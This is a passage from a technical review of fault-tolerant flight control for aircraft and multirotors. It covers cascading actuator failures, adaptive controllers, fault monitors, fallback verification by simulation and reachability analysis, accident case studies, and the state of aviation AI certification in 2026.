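Marquis and Farhood's 2026 controllers for the CZ-150 receive a description of the fault and adapt to it without learning in flight. In effect, engineers train a family of controllers in advance and select one during flight. This is easier to verify than the F-15's approach because the network doesn't change after testing. Before the first flight, engineers can test all 15 stuck positions used in training (five for each of three control surfaces), along with many positions in between. Covering two surfaces stuck at once would add 75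 combinations to test.

The weakness is the fault description, because a real diagnosis takes time and can be wrong. Suppose an aileron jams at half travel, and the diagnosis gives the right angle but the wrong direction. The controller then moves the other aileron the wrong way. With the coefficients of the aileron example, this doubles the initial roll acceleration from 0.87 rad/s² with no correction to 1.75 rad/s². Feedback may eventually overcome the error, but it has less of the working aileron's travel left to do so.

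An adaptive controller still needs a monitor. If it learns in flight, its behaviour after a fault may differ from anything engineers tested, and faulty sensor data can make it learn the wrong behaviour. The 2021 ASTM standard includes an appendix on such a case, an uncrewed aircraft with a neural network that learns the difference between the design model and the real aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues report that a human safety pilot was the fallback in flight tests of that design. They also describe a proposed autopilot that learns in flight, with a conventional recovery function as the first fallback and the pilot as the second.

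The monitor for an adaptive controller should check whether the aircraft still follows its commands, how much actuator travel remains, and whether the estimated coefficients have settled. A large difference from the healthy model is no longer a reason to switch, because the controller is supposed to handle it. If the aircraft is following its commands with travel to spare, adaptation can continue within tighter limits. If errors are growing or an actuator is close to its limit, the aircraft should switch while it still has enough control for a fallback to work, and that fallback should not depend on the same diagnosis.

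## How one actuator fault leads to another

A fallback designed for one failed actuator relies on the others to keep working, but one actuator fault can cause another or make it more likely. Such a cascade can happen in five main ways.

| Route | How the first fault reaches another actuator | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Load transfer | Healthy actuators take over the missing thrust or moment and lose their reserve | Immediate, with extra wear over hours |
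| Shared supply | A leak, short circuit or voltage drop weakens everything on the same line | Milliseconds to minutes |
| Debris or vibration | A broken part hits another actuator or its wiring, or shakes it apart | Under a second to a few seconds |
| Heat | Higher current warms the motors that take over the load | Minutes |
| Controller | Larger, faster commands saturate or wear out the remaining actuators | Seconds to hours |

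### Eight rotors reduced to six

This example uses a multirotor with eight identical rotors evenly spaced around its centre, on arms of length ℓ. Rotor 1 is at the front, the numbers run clockwise, and opposite rotors turn in opposite directions. The matrix below converts rotor thrusts into lift and moments. Each row gives the lift or one moment as the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the corresponding rotor's thrust.

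| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Roll to the left (× ℓ) | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 |
| Pitch up (× ℓ) | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Yaw (× κ) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Here κ is the torque a rotor produces per unit of thrust. If each rotor's thrust in a healthy hover counts as 1, the total lift is 8 and the moments are zero. Suppose no rotor can produce a thrust of more than 2.

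If rotor 1 fails, the lift falls from 8 to 7 and the nose drops. Shutting down rotor 5 as well restores the balance, because the columns for the other six rotors add up to zero in all three moment rows. Each of the six then has to produce 8/6 of its original thrust, an increase of 33 per cent. Thrust grows with the square of rotor speed, so they turn about 15 per cent faster. Ideal power grows with thrust to the power 1.5, so each needs about 54 per cent more power.

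The aircraft can still hover, but it has less thrust available for correcting its attitude. The largest pitch moment is the most the rotors can produce while lift stays at 8, roll and yaw moments stay at zero, and each rotor's thrust stays between 0 and 2. With rotors 1 and 5 off, the aircraft reaches this maximum when rotors 2, 3, 7 and 8 run at full thrust and rotors 4 and 6 are stopped. The table gives the results in units of hover thrust times ℓ.

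| Condition | Thrust per working rotor in hover | Largest pitch moment | Largest roll moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight working | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Rotors 1 and 5 off | 1.33 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| The same, with supply voltage down 10% | 1.33 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Rotors 2 and 6 off as well | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Pitch control falls more than roll control because the missing rotors were at the front and back. The third row combines load transfer with a shared power supply. If a short circuit at the failed motor lowers the voltage by 10 per cent and top speed falls in proportion, maximum thrust drops by 19 per cent, from 2 to 1.62. That would have little effect on a healthy aircraft in hover, but here it removes more than half of the remaining control. In the last row, a second failure leaves four rotors at their limit, so the aircraft can hover only if nothing disturbs it.

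Which rotor fails second also matters. If debris from rotor 1 destroys both its neighbours, rotors 2 and 8, no rotor is left in front of the centre to hold the nose up. Only rotors 3 and 7 can then produce lift without tipping the aircraft forward, and together they support half its weight.

The result also depends on which way the rotors turn. More often, neighbouring rotors turn in opposite directions, so rotors directly across the frame from each other turn the same way. Shutting down rotors 1 and 5 then leaves two rotors turning one way and four the other. To cancel the yaw, those two would have to produce twice their hover thrust. A better response is to keep rotor 5 running and spread the load unevenly, so that no rotor carries more than about 41 per cent extra.

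### Heat and the controller's own commands

A motor's current is roughly proportional to its torque, which is roughly proportional to the rotor's thrust. The six remaining motors therefore draw 33 per cent more current. Heat in the windings grows with the square of current, so it rises by 78 per cent. If the windings normally run 60°C above the air temperature and the cooling stays the same, they will reach about 107°C above it.

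By a common rule of thumb, motor insulation ages twice as fast for every 10°C hotter it runs, so here it ages about 25 times as fast. If each motor's failure rate rises by the same factor, from 1 in 100,000 per hour to 25 in 100,000, the chance that one of the six motors fails during a ten-minute return is about 1 in 4,000. Heat alone is therefore a reason to land soon, but not to abandon a controlled return, unless the motors were already close to their temperature limit.

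The controller can add to the heat if it responds too strongly to vibration from a damaged propeller. Van Beers and colleagues explain that filters designed for a healthy aircraft let some of this vibration into the motion measurements, and the controller responds with rapid commands to every rotor, including the undamaged ones. If these commands make a motor's current swing smoothly between zero and twice its average, the windings produce 50 per cent more heat. Combined with the extra load, this raises the heat to about 2.7 times that of a healthy hover.

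If one of two ailerons jams, the other has to move twice as far to produce the same correction. At the same frequency, it also has to move twice as fast, so its servo may reach its speed limit or wear out sooner. Training a controller only on healthy aircraft does not teach it to limit such movements.

### Two test aircraft that lost several rotors

On two electric test aircraft, losing a single propeller blade led to the loss of several rotors. In February 2022, Joby Aviation was testing a remotely piloted aircraft with six tilting propellers. According to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* of the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the aircraft reached 181 knots in a dive, faster than it was expected to fly in service. A blade broke off propeller 3, on the inner right wing, and hit propeller 4 further out. Propeller 4 lost a blade and then separated from the aircraft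 along with its motor.

Propeller 3 kept turning, badly out of balance. Propeller 6, on the right side of the tail, then lost a blade, and its motor also came off. More motors came off, and the aircraft broke up. Investigators found propellers 1 and 5 intact on the ground, still attached to their motors, so those two had come off without a blade failure.

The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2024) describes a cascade that spread mainly through wiring. In August 2023, an eight-rotor prototype, G-EVTL, was hovering at about 30 feet under remote control. The test team had shut down rotor 1 to see how the aircraft performed without it. A blade came off rotor 3 after a glued joint failed, and the imbalance broke the pylon that held the rotor's motor. Rotor 3 was still producing thrust, which swung the broken pylon upwards and damaged the wiring.

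The damage cut two of the aircraft's six data lines and made a third unreliable. The flight computers had been receiving the tilt angle of rotor 4 through this third line. When they lost that reading, they commanded rotor 4 to stop, as designed. They also lost contact with rotor 7, probably because the electronics driving its motor had reset, and treated its speed as zero. The aircraft had now lost the thrust of three rotors because of one broken blade.

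The control software had also made an error before that. Rotor 3's own electronics had shut it down, but for the first second the flight control laws overestimated its speed. To compensate, they slowed rotors 4 and 8, which were on the same wing as rotor 3.

Rotor 1 restarted automatically, as planned. But the right wing now had one working rotor and the left wing had four, so keeping the aircraft level probably meant limiting thrust on the left. The aircraft stayed roughly level and hit the ground about three seconds after the blade came off. It was descending at 19 feet per second, nearly twice the rate its landing gear could absorb.

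The two accidents differed in how much warning the data contained. On the Joby aircraft, vibration at propeller 3 grew rapidly before the first blade broke, and the position of that propeller's tilt actuator oscillated. On earlier flights, this actuator had also been more active in cruise than the one at propeller 2, the mirror-image propeller on the other wing. A monitor that compared mirrored actuators could have flagged this difference before the accident, but it could not have shown that a blade would break.

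G-EVTL's data contained no such sign. The manufacturer calculated that 5 per cent of the glued area was enough to hold the blade's outer shell in place, so the joint could lose most of its strength while the blade kept working normally. A monitor can detect a fault like this only after the first failure, so monitoring has to focus on the second.

### Independent and linked faults

Suppose an actuator has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour of flight. If two actuators fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

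(1/100,000)² = 1 in 10 billion

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the first actuator's faults also take out the second. The chance of losing both this way is

0.05 × 1/100,000 = 5 in 10 million

This is 5,000 times the figure for independent failures. The 5 per cent is an illustration, and a new type of aircraft rarely has enough failure records to establish the real share.

The eight-rotor aircraft has 28 possible pairs of rotors, so the chance of two independent faults in an hour is about 3 in a billion. If 5 per cent of rotor faults cause another rotor to fail, the chance of a linked double failure in an hour is 4 in a million. A fleet flying 100,000 hours a year would then have a linked double failure about every two and a half years, compared with an independent one about every 3,600 years.

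Making every actuator ten times as reliable cuts the probability of two independent faults by a factor of 100, but the probability of two linked faults by only a factor of 10. Extra actuators don't help much either if the same event can disable them all. Reducing the share of faults that are linked is often more effective, for example by routing the wires separately or putting a barrier between neighbouring rotors.

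United Airlines Flight 232 shows how one event can disable separate systems. In July 1989, the fan disk in the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart at 37,000 feet. The aircraft had three independent hydraulic systems, with separate fluid and separately routed pipes, and any one of them was enough for continued flight and landing. The NTSB found in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) that the engine failure had disabled all three. Debris cut pipes belonging to two of them in the right side of the tail, and parts of the third came away with the engine's hydraulic pumps.

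The DC-10 had no manual backup for its control surfaces. The crew steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines for about 40 minutes and reached an airport. In the last 20 seconds the aircraft was flying at about 215 knots and sinking at 1,620 feet per minute. Its right wing dropped and hit the runway first, the aircraft broke up, and 111 of the 296 people on board died. An aviation safety specialist quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Flying* said design engineers expected a loss of all three hydraulic systems about once every 300 years.

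If an engine counts as an actuator, this was a one-step cascade from the engine to the hydraulics. The control surfaces had a common-cause failure, in which one event disabled them together, rather than one surface's failure causing the next. The NTSB saw no inherent safety advantage in adding more hydraulic systems of the same kind. It recommended research into backup controls with a different power source.

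Faults can also accumulate on an aircraft without one causing another. Van Beers and colleagues cite the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed near Jakarta in January 2021 with 62 people on board. Maintenance logs had recorded problems with its autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, 65 times since 2013 (TimesLIVE, *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash*, 2022). On the last flight, the left thrust lever moved back while the right one stayed where it was (Aviacionline, *Pilot error the main cause of the Sriwijaya Air crash*).

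These accounts point to a long-standing fault that the crew did not correct in time. They contain no evidence that one failed actuator damaged another, so the accident doesn't belong with the cascades. The distinction affects the remedy because a fault that builds up over months gives mechanics time to repair the aircraft between flights, especially if the monitor keeps its baseline from one flight to the next, whereas on G-EVTL there were three seconds.

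### What a cascade does to the monitor

The first fault changes the residual's normal value. In the aileron example, suppose the right aileron jams at 0.1 radians and the controller holds the left one at −0.1 to keep the wings level. The healthy model predicts a roll acceleration of −1 rad/s² from that command, but the aircraft isn't rolling, so the residual stays at 1 rad/s², four times the normal noise.

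With the original settings (k = 1, h = 5), the cumulative sum grows by 3 per sample. After one minute it has reached 9,000, and even if the residual returned to zero, the sum would take three minutes to fall back below its limit. The alarm is already on, so a second fault cannot trigger it. To detect a second fault, the monitor has to reset and compare the motion with a model of the damaged aircraft.

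Keipour and colleagues' monitor needs at least eight seconds to learn that model, but G-EVTL hit the ground in three. If the second fault occurs while the monitor is still learning, the monitor includes it in the new baseline. Preparing a model for each likely first fault before the flight would avoid the wait, if the monitor identifies the first fault correctly.

Continuous adaptation can hide a later fault even when there is plenty of time to detect it. With the right aileron jammed, each radian of command produces a roll acceleration of 5 rad/s² instead of 10. Suppose the left aileron then loses 20 per cent of its effectiveness over ten minutes, reducing the figure to 4. If the controls move enough, an estimator with a one-second memory tracks this decline almost perfectly, so its prediction errors stay close to zero while the aircraft loses a fifth of its remaining roll control.

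One solution is to save a fixed copy of the model shortly after the first fault. Comparing the current estimate of 4 with the saved value of 5 reveals the second decline. The monitor should also keep the healthy model, because the drop from its value of 10 shows how much control the aircraft has lost in total.

Two faults are also harder to identify than one. The matrix for the eight-rotor aircraft has eight columns but only four rows, so different combinations of weak rotors can produce exactly the same motion. Suppose rotors 1 and 5 are off, and rotors 2 and 6 each lose a tenth of their thrust. The lift falls and the moments stay at zero. The same loss in rotors 3 and 7, or in 4 and 8, has the same effect, and a downdraught or a heavier payload could too.

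Rotor speeds and currents help distinguish between these explanations. A rotor that turns more slowly than commanded suggests a fault in the motor or its power supply. If the rotor turns at the commanded speed but draws less current than usual, it may have lost part of a blade.

The spare columns also allow another test input. The controller can raise the thrust of rotors 2 and 6 slightly and lower that of rotors 3 and 7 by the same amount. If all four are healthy, the changes cancel in every row of the matrix, and the aircraft moves only slightly because the motors respond at slightly different speeds. If one pair is weak, the lift changes, and if only one rotor is weak, the aircraft also tilts. This test would disturb a camera or payload much less than rocking the whole aircraft. It uses some of the remaining thrust reserve, so the controller should stop the test if a motor is near its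 limit.

A second fault may also take a controller outside its trained envelope, even if the first did not. For example, a second stuck surface would take Marquis and Farhood's controllers outside theirs.

The fallback may also depend on the actuator that fails next. A recoverable set calculated for six working rotors is too large for five. When the fallback chooses a safe state, it should therefore treat some working actuators as suspect, starting with those beside the failed one and those that share its power or data lines. A safe state that the aircraft can reach without them is usually the better choice, even if it means abandoning more of the mission.

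The eight-rotor aircraft doesn't always have that choice. With rotor 1 gone and both its neighbours suspect, it cannot hover level without relying on a suspect rotor. A long return flight would give those rotors more time to fail. If the ground below is clear, the fallback should start a controlled descent immediately, while the aircraft still has six rotors to slow it before touchdown. If there are people below, the aircraft may have to fly a little further first, despite the risk.

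## Testing the monitor and the fallback against sequences of faults

Before relying on a monitor and a fallback, engineers have to show that they can handle any plausible sequence of faults. The monitor has to raise the alarm while the fallback can still recover the aircraft, and the fallback has to reach a safe state with the actuators that still work. A second or third fault, whenever it occurs, must not disable the monitor or leave the fallback relying on a model that is no longer correct. Brat and Pai recommend checking that the operating conditions assumed in the design match those in service. For a damaged aircraft, the assumed conditions have to include the damage.

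The fallback should be judged by whether it achieved the best outcome available, because some faults make continued flight impossible. The eight-rotor aircraft whose rotors can each produce twice their hover thrust can lose three rotors completely in 56 ways. In 24 of them, the other five rotors cannot support the weight while keeping the aircraft level. In another 24 they can, but only with four rotors at full thrust and nothing left for corrections. The remaining eight leave about 10 per cent of spare lift, and only if the aircraft gives up control of its heading. Most triple failures therefore bring the aircraft down whatever the software does. The best outcome may then be a touchdown the landing gear can absorb or a parachute released high enough to open.

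When a test run ends with the loss of the aircraft, engineers can replay it to find the cause. They first replay it with an alarm at the instant of each fault. If the aircraft survives, the monitor was too slow. If it doesn't, they replay the run again with a fallback that knows the exact damage. If the aircraft survives this time, the likely cause is a wrong diagnosis or an outdated recoverable set. If it is still lost, better software may not help, and the hardware probably needs to change.

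### Tests so far

Two of the most relevant studies of 2026 tested only single faults. Van Beers and colleagues ran 100 noisy quadrotor simulations for each combination of flight path and thrust loss, but only one rotor was weak in any run. They counted a run as a loss of control if the quadrotor strayed more than 30 metres from its path or tilted beyond 90 degrees. This criterion is clear, but a drone flying near people would need a much stricter one.

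Marquis and Farhood evaluated their CZ-150 controllers in sets of 1,000 simulated flights, with one control surface failing at a random moment. They limited stuck positions to half of full travel, because an aileron stuck at its limit might leave too little control to counter wind. Even in their flutter test, only one surface was faulty, and it worked normally again within ten seconds.

Van Beers and colleagues cite work by Ke, Cai and Quan (2023) on flying a quadcopter after one, two or three rotors fail. A controller like that could serve as a fallback, but flying it on an already damaged aircraft does not test the alarm, the switch to the fallback or the interval between failures. The G-EVTL accident, in which a blade came off one rotor after the team had shut down another, came closer to such a test.

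### Counting the cases

Suppose an aircraft has eight actuators, and each can jam, weaken, go dead or oscillate. Three of them fail one after another.

| Choice | Options | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Three different actuators, in order | 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 | 336 |
| A fault mode for each | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 21,504 |
| Two time gaps, with 10 values each | 10 × 10 = 100 | 2,150,400 |
| Flight condition | 50 | 107,520,000 |

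If each run takes 0.6 seconds of computing (a minute of flight at 100 times real speed), the whole set takes about two years on one processor, or 18 hours on a thousand. It makes sense to start with pairs of faults, because one processor can run all 448,000 cases in about three days. Any pair that destroys the aircraft before the third fault arrives also removes many triples from the list.

The ten time gaps should be unevenly spaced, because the processes a second fault might interrupt have very different lengths. A second fault after 0.2 seconds can arrive while the monitor is still confirming the first. After half a second it may arrive during the switch to the fallback, and after five seconds it may arrive while an adaptive monitor that needs eight seconds to learn the damaged aircraft's behaviour is still learning. Testing the effects of heat and wear requires gaps of several minutes,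 and those runs will take longer than 0.6 seconds.

Giving each fault five severities multiplies the count by 125, to 13.4 billion runs, which would keep a thousand processors busy for about three months. The table also includes only one pattern of gusts per case and leaves out actuators that weaken before they jam. As more detail is added, engineers at some point have to sample or search the cases instead of running them all. A well-funded aircraft programme can afford the 13.4 billion runs, but it is harder to know whether the simulator is accurate for an aircraft with two or three faults.

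### Fault injection and hazard analysis

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault during a test, usually by overwriting a signal in software. Where the software injects the fault affects whether the monitor can detect it. If a test freezes the aileron command before the monitor reads it, the monitor correctly predicts the motion from the frozen command and detects no fault, so even a good monitor looks useless. If the test freezes the simulated surface instead, the command keeps changing while the surface stays still, as in a real jam.

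Fault injection also works on real aircraft, as NASA showed by freezing a stabilator in software on its modified F-15. A successful test shows that the system copes with a particular fault injected at a particular moment, but it provides little evidence about faults that nobody included in the tests.

A list of broken actuators would be incomplete for G-EVTL because it would omit rotor 4, which was working until the software shut it down. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) uses a hazard analysis that starts from commands instead of parts. For each command, analysts ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or continue it for too long or too short a time. Asking whether it would be dangerous to give the command "stop rotor 4" should lead an analyst to consider what happens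 if rotor 3 has already failed. The study covered a proposed flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a crewed aircraft, with run-time assurance to prevent collisions.

### Searching for the worst sequences

Adaptive stress testing uses a search algorithm to choose the disturbances in a simulation, including gusts, sensor noise and the timing of faults. The algorithm looks for a sequence d₁, d₂, … that ends in failure and has the highest possible value of

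log p(d₁) + log p(d₂) + …

where p is the probability of each disturbance given what has already happened. Without this sum, the search would keep returning absurd failures, such as a dozen extreme gusts in a row.

Suppose two sequences crash the aircraft. In one, a rotor fails (1 chance in 100,000) and causes a neighbouring rotor to fail (1 in 20), for a score of −14.5. In the other, the same rotor fails just as a 1-in-10,000 gust arrives, for a score of −20.7. The search ranks the first sequence higher because it is 500 times as likely. Researchers first used the method on ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems, to find likely encounters in which two aircraft would still pass dangerously close.

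Any failure the search finds is real, at least in the simulator. If the search finds none, the aircraft may be safe or the algorithm may have looked in the wrong places, and the result alone is not enough to tell which.

A related approach maps the boundary between success and failure. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu tested a simulated aircraft that taxied using a neural network and wing-mounted cameras. After each run, their software updated a statistical model and could choose the next run close to the estimated boundary. With a permitted deviation of 40 feet from the centreline, about half the runs succeeded, and runs that started to the left of the line did much better than those that started to the right. Engineers can then look for the cause of that asymmetry, for example in the training images or the position of the cameras.

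A second fault could be worse if it arrives during the switch to the fallback than if it arrives before or after. There may then be two time gaps between the faults at which the second changes between survivable and fatal. Testing a long gap and a short one, then repeatedly halving the interval between them, could miss both.

### Estimating the probability of rare losses

Adaptive stress testing finds likely failures but does not estimate the total probability of failure. Rare-event simulation is meant to estimate that total. One version, importance sampling, makes rare events more common in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for the change.

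With the illustrative figures used earlier, the eight-rotor aircraft has a linked double failure 4 times per million hours. Instead of waiting for one, engineers can force it to happen in every run. If 300 of 10,000 runs end in a crash, the chance of a crash given this failure is 3 per cent, with a sampling error of about a third of a percentage point. The estimated rate is then

4 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.03 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

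or about one crash in eight million hours. An ordinary simulation would have to cover those eight million hours to produce a single crash on average. The 4 in a million, however, depends on a guess that 5 per cent of rotor faults spread. If the true share is 10 per cent, the crash rate doubles, and more simulation will not reveal the error.

A second version, called splitting, suits dangers that build up gradually. The software starts many runs, keeps those that pass a first danger level, such as 20 degrees of bank, and copies them with new random gusts. It then repeats this at 30 degrees, 40 degrees and so on. If a tenth of the runs pass each of six levels, the overall probability is one in a million, and 6,000 runs may be enough to estimate it. Air-traffic researchers have used splitting to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions. It helps much less with a control surface that suddenly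 jams at full deflection, because there are few intermediate levels at which to copy the runs.

### Proofs by reachability analysis

Simulation tests one flight at a time. Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state the aircraft could reach from a range of starting points, under any disturbance within stated limits. If that set contains no unsafe state, this proves that the modeled aircraft cannot reach one under those conditions.

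Take the aircraft from the aileron example, with a fallback that opposes roll by setting δ = −0.8p. Let the ailerons' effectiveness b be anywhere from 5 to 10, and let gusts add a roll acceleration w of up to 0.5 rad/s² in either direction:

ṗ = −(2 + 0.8b)p + w

At the lowest effectiveness, the term in brackets is 6. At a roll rate of 0.083 rad/s (4.8 degrees per second), the restoring acceleration is 6 × 0.083 = 0.5 rad/s², enough to cancel the strongest gust. A roll rate that starts below 0.083 rad/s can therefore never exceed it.

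The proof holds however often b changes during the flight, provided b stays between 5 and 10. It therefore covers every sequence of faults that leaves at least half the effectiveness, whatever the time between faults. No number of simulations could cover every such sequence. If a second fault lowers b to 2.5, the proof no longer applies and the roll rate can reach 7.2 degrees per second.

Real aircraft and neural networks are much harder to analyse. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to verify networks that compress the very large decision tables of ACAS X. The Reluplex tool verified ten properties of early versions, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. A later comparison found no tool that was both complete and able to handle large problems. A simple fallback is much easier to verify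 with these methods than a learned controller, and it is also the part that must be proved for the safety argument to hold.

Christensen and colleagues use a different method for two simplified versions of ACAS X. They compare the network's output with the original table at every point on a grid and store a correction wherever the two differ. In their best designs, the network reproduces at least 97 per cent of the data, and a small lookup table supplies the rest. This works because the original table defines the correct output. No such table exists for moving control surfaces after three faults, but engineers could write one for the choice of safe state, with an entry for each combination of faults, and check the software against every entry.

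### Real hardware and scale models

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real flight computers, and often the real servos and wiring, to a simulated aircraft. The test can reveal timing problems that a pure simulation may leave out. They could cut a data line or lower the supply voltage and see whether a motor's electronics reset, as rotor 7's probably did on G-EVTL, and whether the monitor still raises its alarm on time. Airliner manufacturers build full-size test rigs of this kind, known as iron birds.

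A rig has to run in real time, so the 107 million one-minute cases would take about 204 years on one rig, while 10,000 of them would take about a week. The best 10,000 to run are probably the sequences with the smallest margins in simulation, plus a random sample to check that the simulation ranked them correctly. The aerodynamics still come from software, so a rig cannot show whether the simulated aircraft flies like the real one.

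Flying a small model can test the monitor and the fallback against sequences of faults. For its motion to match that of the full-size aircraft, a model at scale N must fly at √N times the full-size speed, and everything then happens 1/√N times as fast. NASA used a 5.5 per cent scale model of an airliner to study loss of control. At that scale the motion is about 4.3 times as fast, so a monitor and fallback that need 0.6 seconds on the full-size aircraft must finish in 0.14 seconds on the model.

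Crashing a scale model costs far less than crashing the real aircraft, so engineers can fly it into stalls and inject faults that they would never risk with a crew. But air behaves somewhat differently around a small wing, particularly near the stall. Motors, wiring and structure also scale differently, so tests on a model reveal little about whether heat, debris or a short circuit would spread a fault on the full-size aircraft.

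### What a series of successes proves

If each independent trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 1,000 trials, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below about 0.3 per cent. With one failure in n trials, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.47 per cent for 1,000 trials.

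All of Marquis and Farhood's controllers remained stable in the tests with surfaces stuck at a fixed angle. For 1,000 independent flights, that gives the 0.3 per cent limit. But the flights were divided among three surfaces and nine stuck positions, or about 37 flights per combination, so the limit for a rudder stuck at a particular angle is only about 8 per cent. Neither figure applies to double faults or to a fault that the controller has not been told about.

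The limit also depends on how often each sequence appears in the sample. Suppose a team simulates 1,000 triple failures on the eight-rotor aircraft, chosen at random from the 336 ordered triples, and the fallback works every time. In about 48 of them, one rotor fails first and then both its neighbours fail. For those sequences the limit is 3/48, or about 6 per cent. If flying debris makes them half of all real triple failures, they alone could add about 3 percentage points to the fallback's failure probability, ten times the limit for the whole sample.

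For the same reason, the 107 million planned cases do not give a failure probability of 3 in 107 million. Engineers choose those cases to cover a grid, not to randomly sample what happens in service. The results also apply only to the software version tested, so a team that retrains a controller, or repairs a fallback after a failed run, needs new trials. Marquis and Farhood, for example, varied the size of the adjustment that an auxiliary network could make to the main one. With an oscillating rudder, the average peak error was about 20 metres at settings of 32 and 64, but more than 150 metres at 48.

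Direct testing is impractical for failure rates as low as those required of airliners. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion per hour would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues cite an even higher estimate of hundreds of billions of hours for autonomous control systems.

Testing is manageable, at least in simulation, if the rate of first failures is treated separately from the chance that the fallback then fails. If each of eight rotors fails once per 100,000 flight hours, first failures occur 8 times per 100,000 flight hours. To keep the resulting crashes below one per billion flight hours, the fallback may fail after at most 1 in 80,000 of these failures. Showing this takes 240,000 successful runs, each with a rotor failure, or about 40 hours on one processor. The calculation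 is sound if the simulator is accurate and the runs include later faults as often as they really occur.

### Whether the simulator is right after several faults

Engineers normally check a simulator against flights of a healthy aircraft. Some then add data from single faults. Neither check is enough for a pair of faults, because the effects may not simply add up. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes that two faults cause separately, the change they cause together is

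Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₁₂

and no test of a single fault reveals the interaction Δ₁₂. The voltage drop on the eight-rotor aircraft, which matters little until two rotors are off, is an interaction of this kind. A simulator that includes the power supply will predict it. If it gives every motor a fixed maximum thrust, it won't, however well it matches each single fault.

With eight actuators and four fault modes, there are 32 single faults, 448 pairs and 3,584 triples, ignoring order and timing. A team might test all 32 single faults in flight, on models if necessary, but it could not test thousands of combinations that way. It has to choose pairs that are physically likely to interact, such as neighbouring rotors, actuators on the same power line and surfaces that share a data line.

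The Delft experiments show how wrong a simulator can be about even one fault. Van Beers and colleagues' real quadrotor lost control in the figure of eight at a 21.5 per cent loss of thrust, compared with 80 per cent in simulation, even though the real flights were gentler. The real figure of eight had an amplitude of 2 metres and was flown at 2.5 metres per second, compared with 5 metres and 5 metres per second in simulation, so the typical turning acceleration (speed squared divided by amplitude) was nearly 40 per cent lower. Running millions of fault sequences in that simulator would have given very precise but inaccurate results for the real aircraft.

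When a value such as the motors' response time is uncertain, engineers can simulate each case with several plausible versions of the aircraft and pass the case only if every version survives. Running all 107 million cases with twenty versions would take a thousand processors about two weeks. This method does not help with an effect that is missing from every version, as the vibration of cut blades was at Delft.

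A better way to check the simulator is to record its predictions for a few dozen pairs of faults, then test those pairs on a rig or a small aircraft. The team should compare detection delay, peak bank angle and remaining actuator travel as well as survival, because a simulator can predict survival correctly for the wrong reasons. If the errors are larger for pairs than for single faults, the team should trust its predictions for triples even less. Agreement between the predictions and the tests would support the simulator only for similar faults and flight conditions, but it would be much stronger evidence than another million simulated runs.

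EUROCAE's *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL* already describes a structured way to use simulation as certification evidence of how a vertical take-off aircraft handles. Extending this to an aircraft with two interacting faults would need test data from aircraft with such faults, which are the scarcest data.

### How safety assessment treats combined failures

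American and European rules for large airliners require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as fewer than about one per billion flight hours. The rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophic one. Requirements for small uncrewed aircraft vary with the risk to people.

Analysts draw a fault tree to trace each dangerous outcome back to combinations of smaller failures. They can multiply the probabilities of two failures only if they are independent. To check for independence, they look for parts installed close together, events such as fire or flying debris that could damage several parts, and design or maintenance errors that several parts share.

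The guidance attributes a cascade to the failure that started it. If a broken blade by itself leads to the loss of two more rotors and then the aircraft, the manufacturer cannot claim the tiny probability of three independent failures. Injecting three faults independently at random times can show how the aircraft responds to them, but not how likely one fault is to cause the next.

The monitor can also fail silently, with no sign of the problem until an actuator fails and no alarm comes. When two failures together would be catastrophic and one can stay hidden for more than one flight, the airliner rules limit the chance that the hidden failure is present to 1 in 1,000, among other conditions. A monitor that fails once per 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours to meet that limit. A simple self-test before every flight would reveal most such failures. It should inject a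 false fault signal and confirm that the alarm reaches the switch, since testing the computer alone could miss a broken connection.

### What regulators accept as evidence in 2026

Neither the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has finished its rules for machine learning. EASA published its first proposal, a set of specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

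The most relevant guidance for a learned flight controller is the draft third issue of EASA's AI concept paper, released in June 2026 for a ten-week consultation. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, which Marquis and Farhood's controllers use, and to what EASA calls Level 3 AI. An EASA paper for an international aviation meeting defines Level 3 as automated operation with little or no real-time human intervention. An autonomous aircraft that detects its own damage and chooses where to come down would probably be Level 3.

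The rules are not yet final, but EASA reports that it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design. Christensen and colleagues explain that under this guidance applicants have to show stable behaviour across the whole range of intended operating conditions, including rare cases, and that a finite set of tests cannot establish this on its own.

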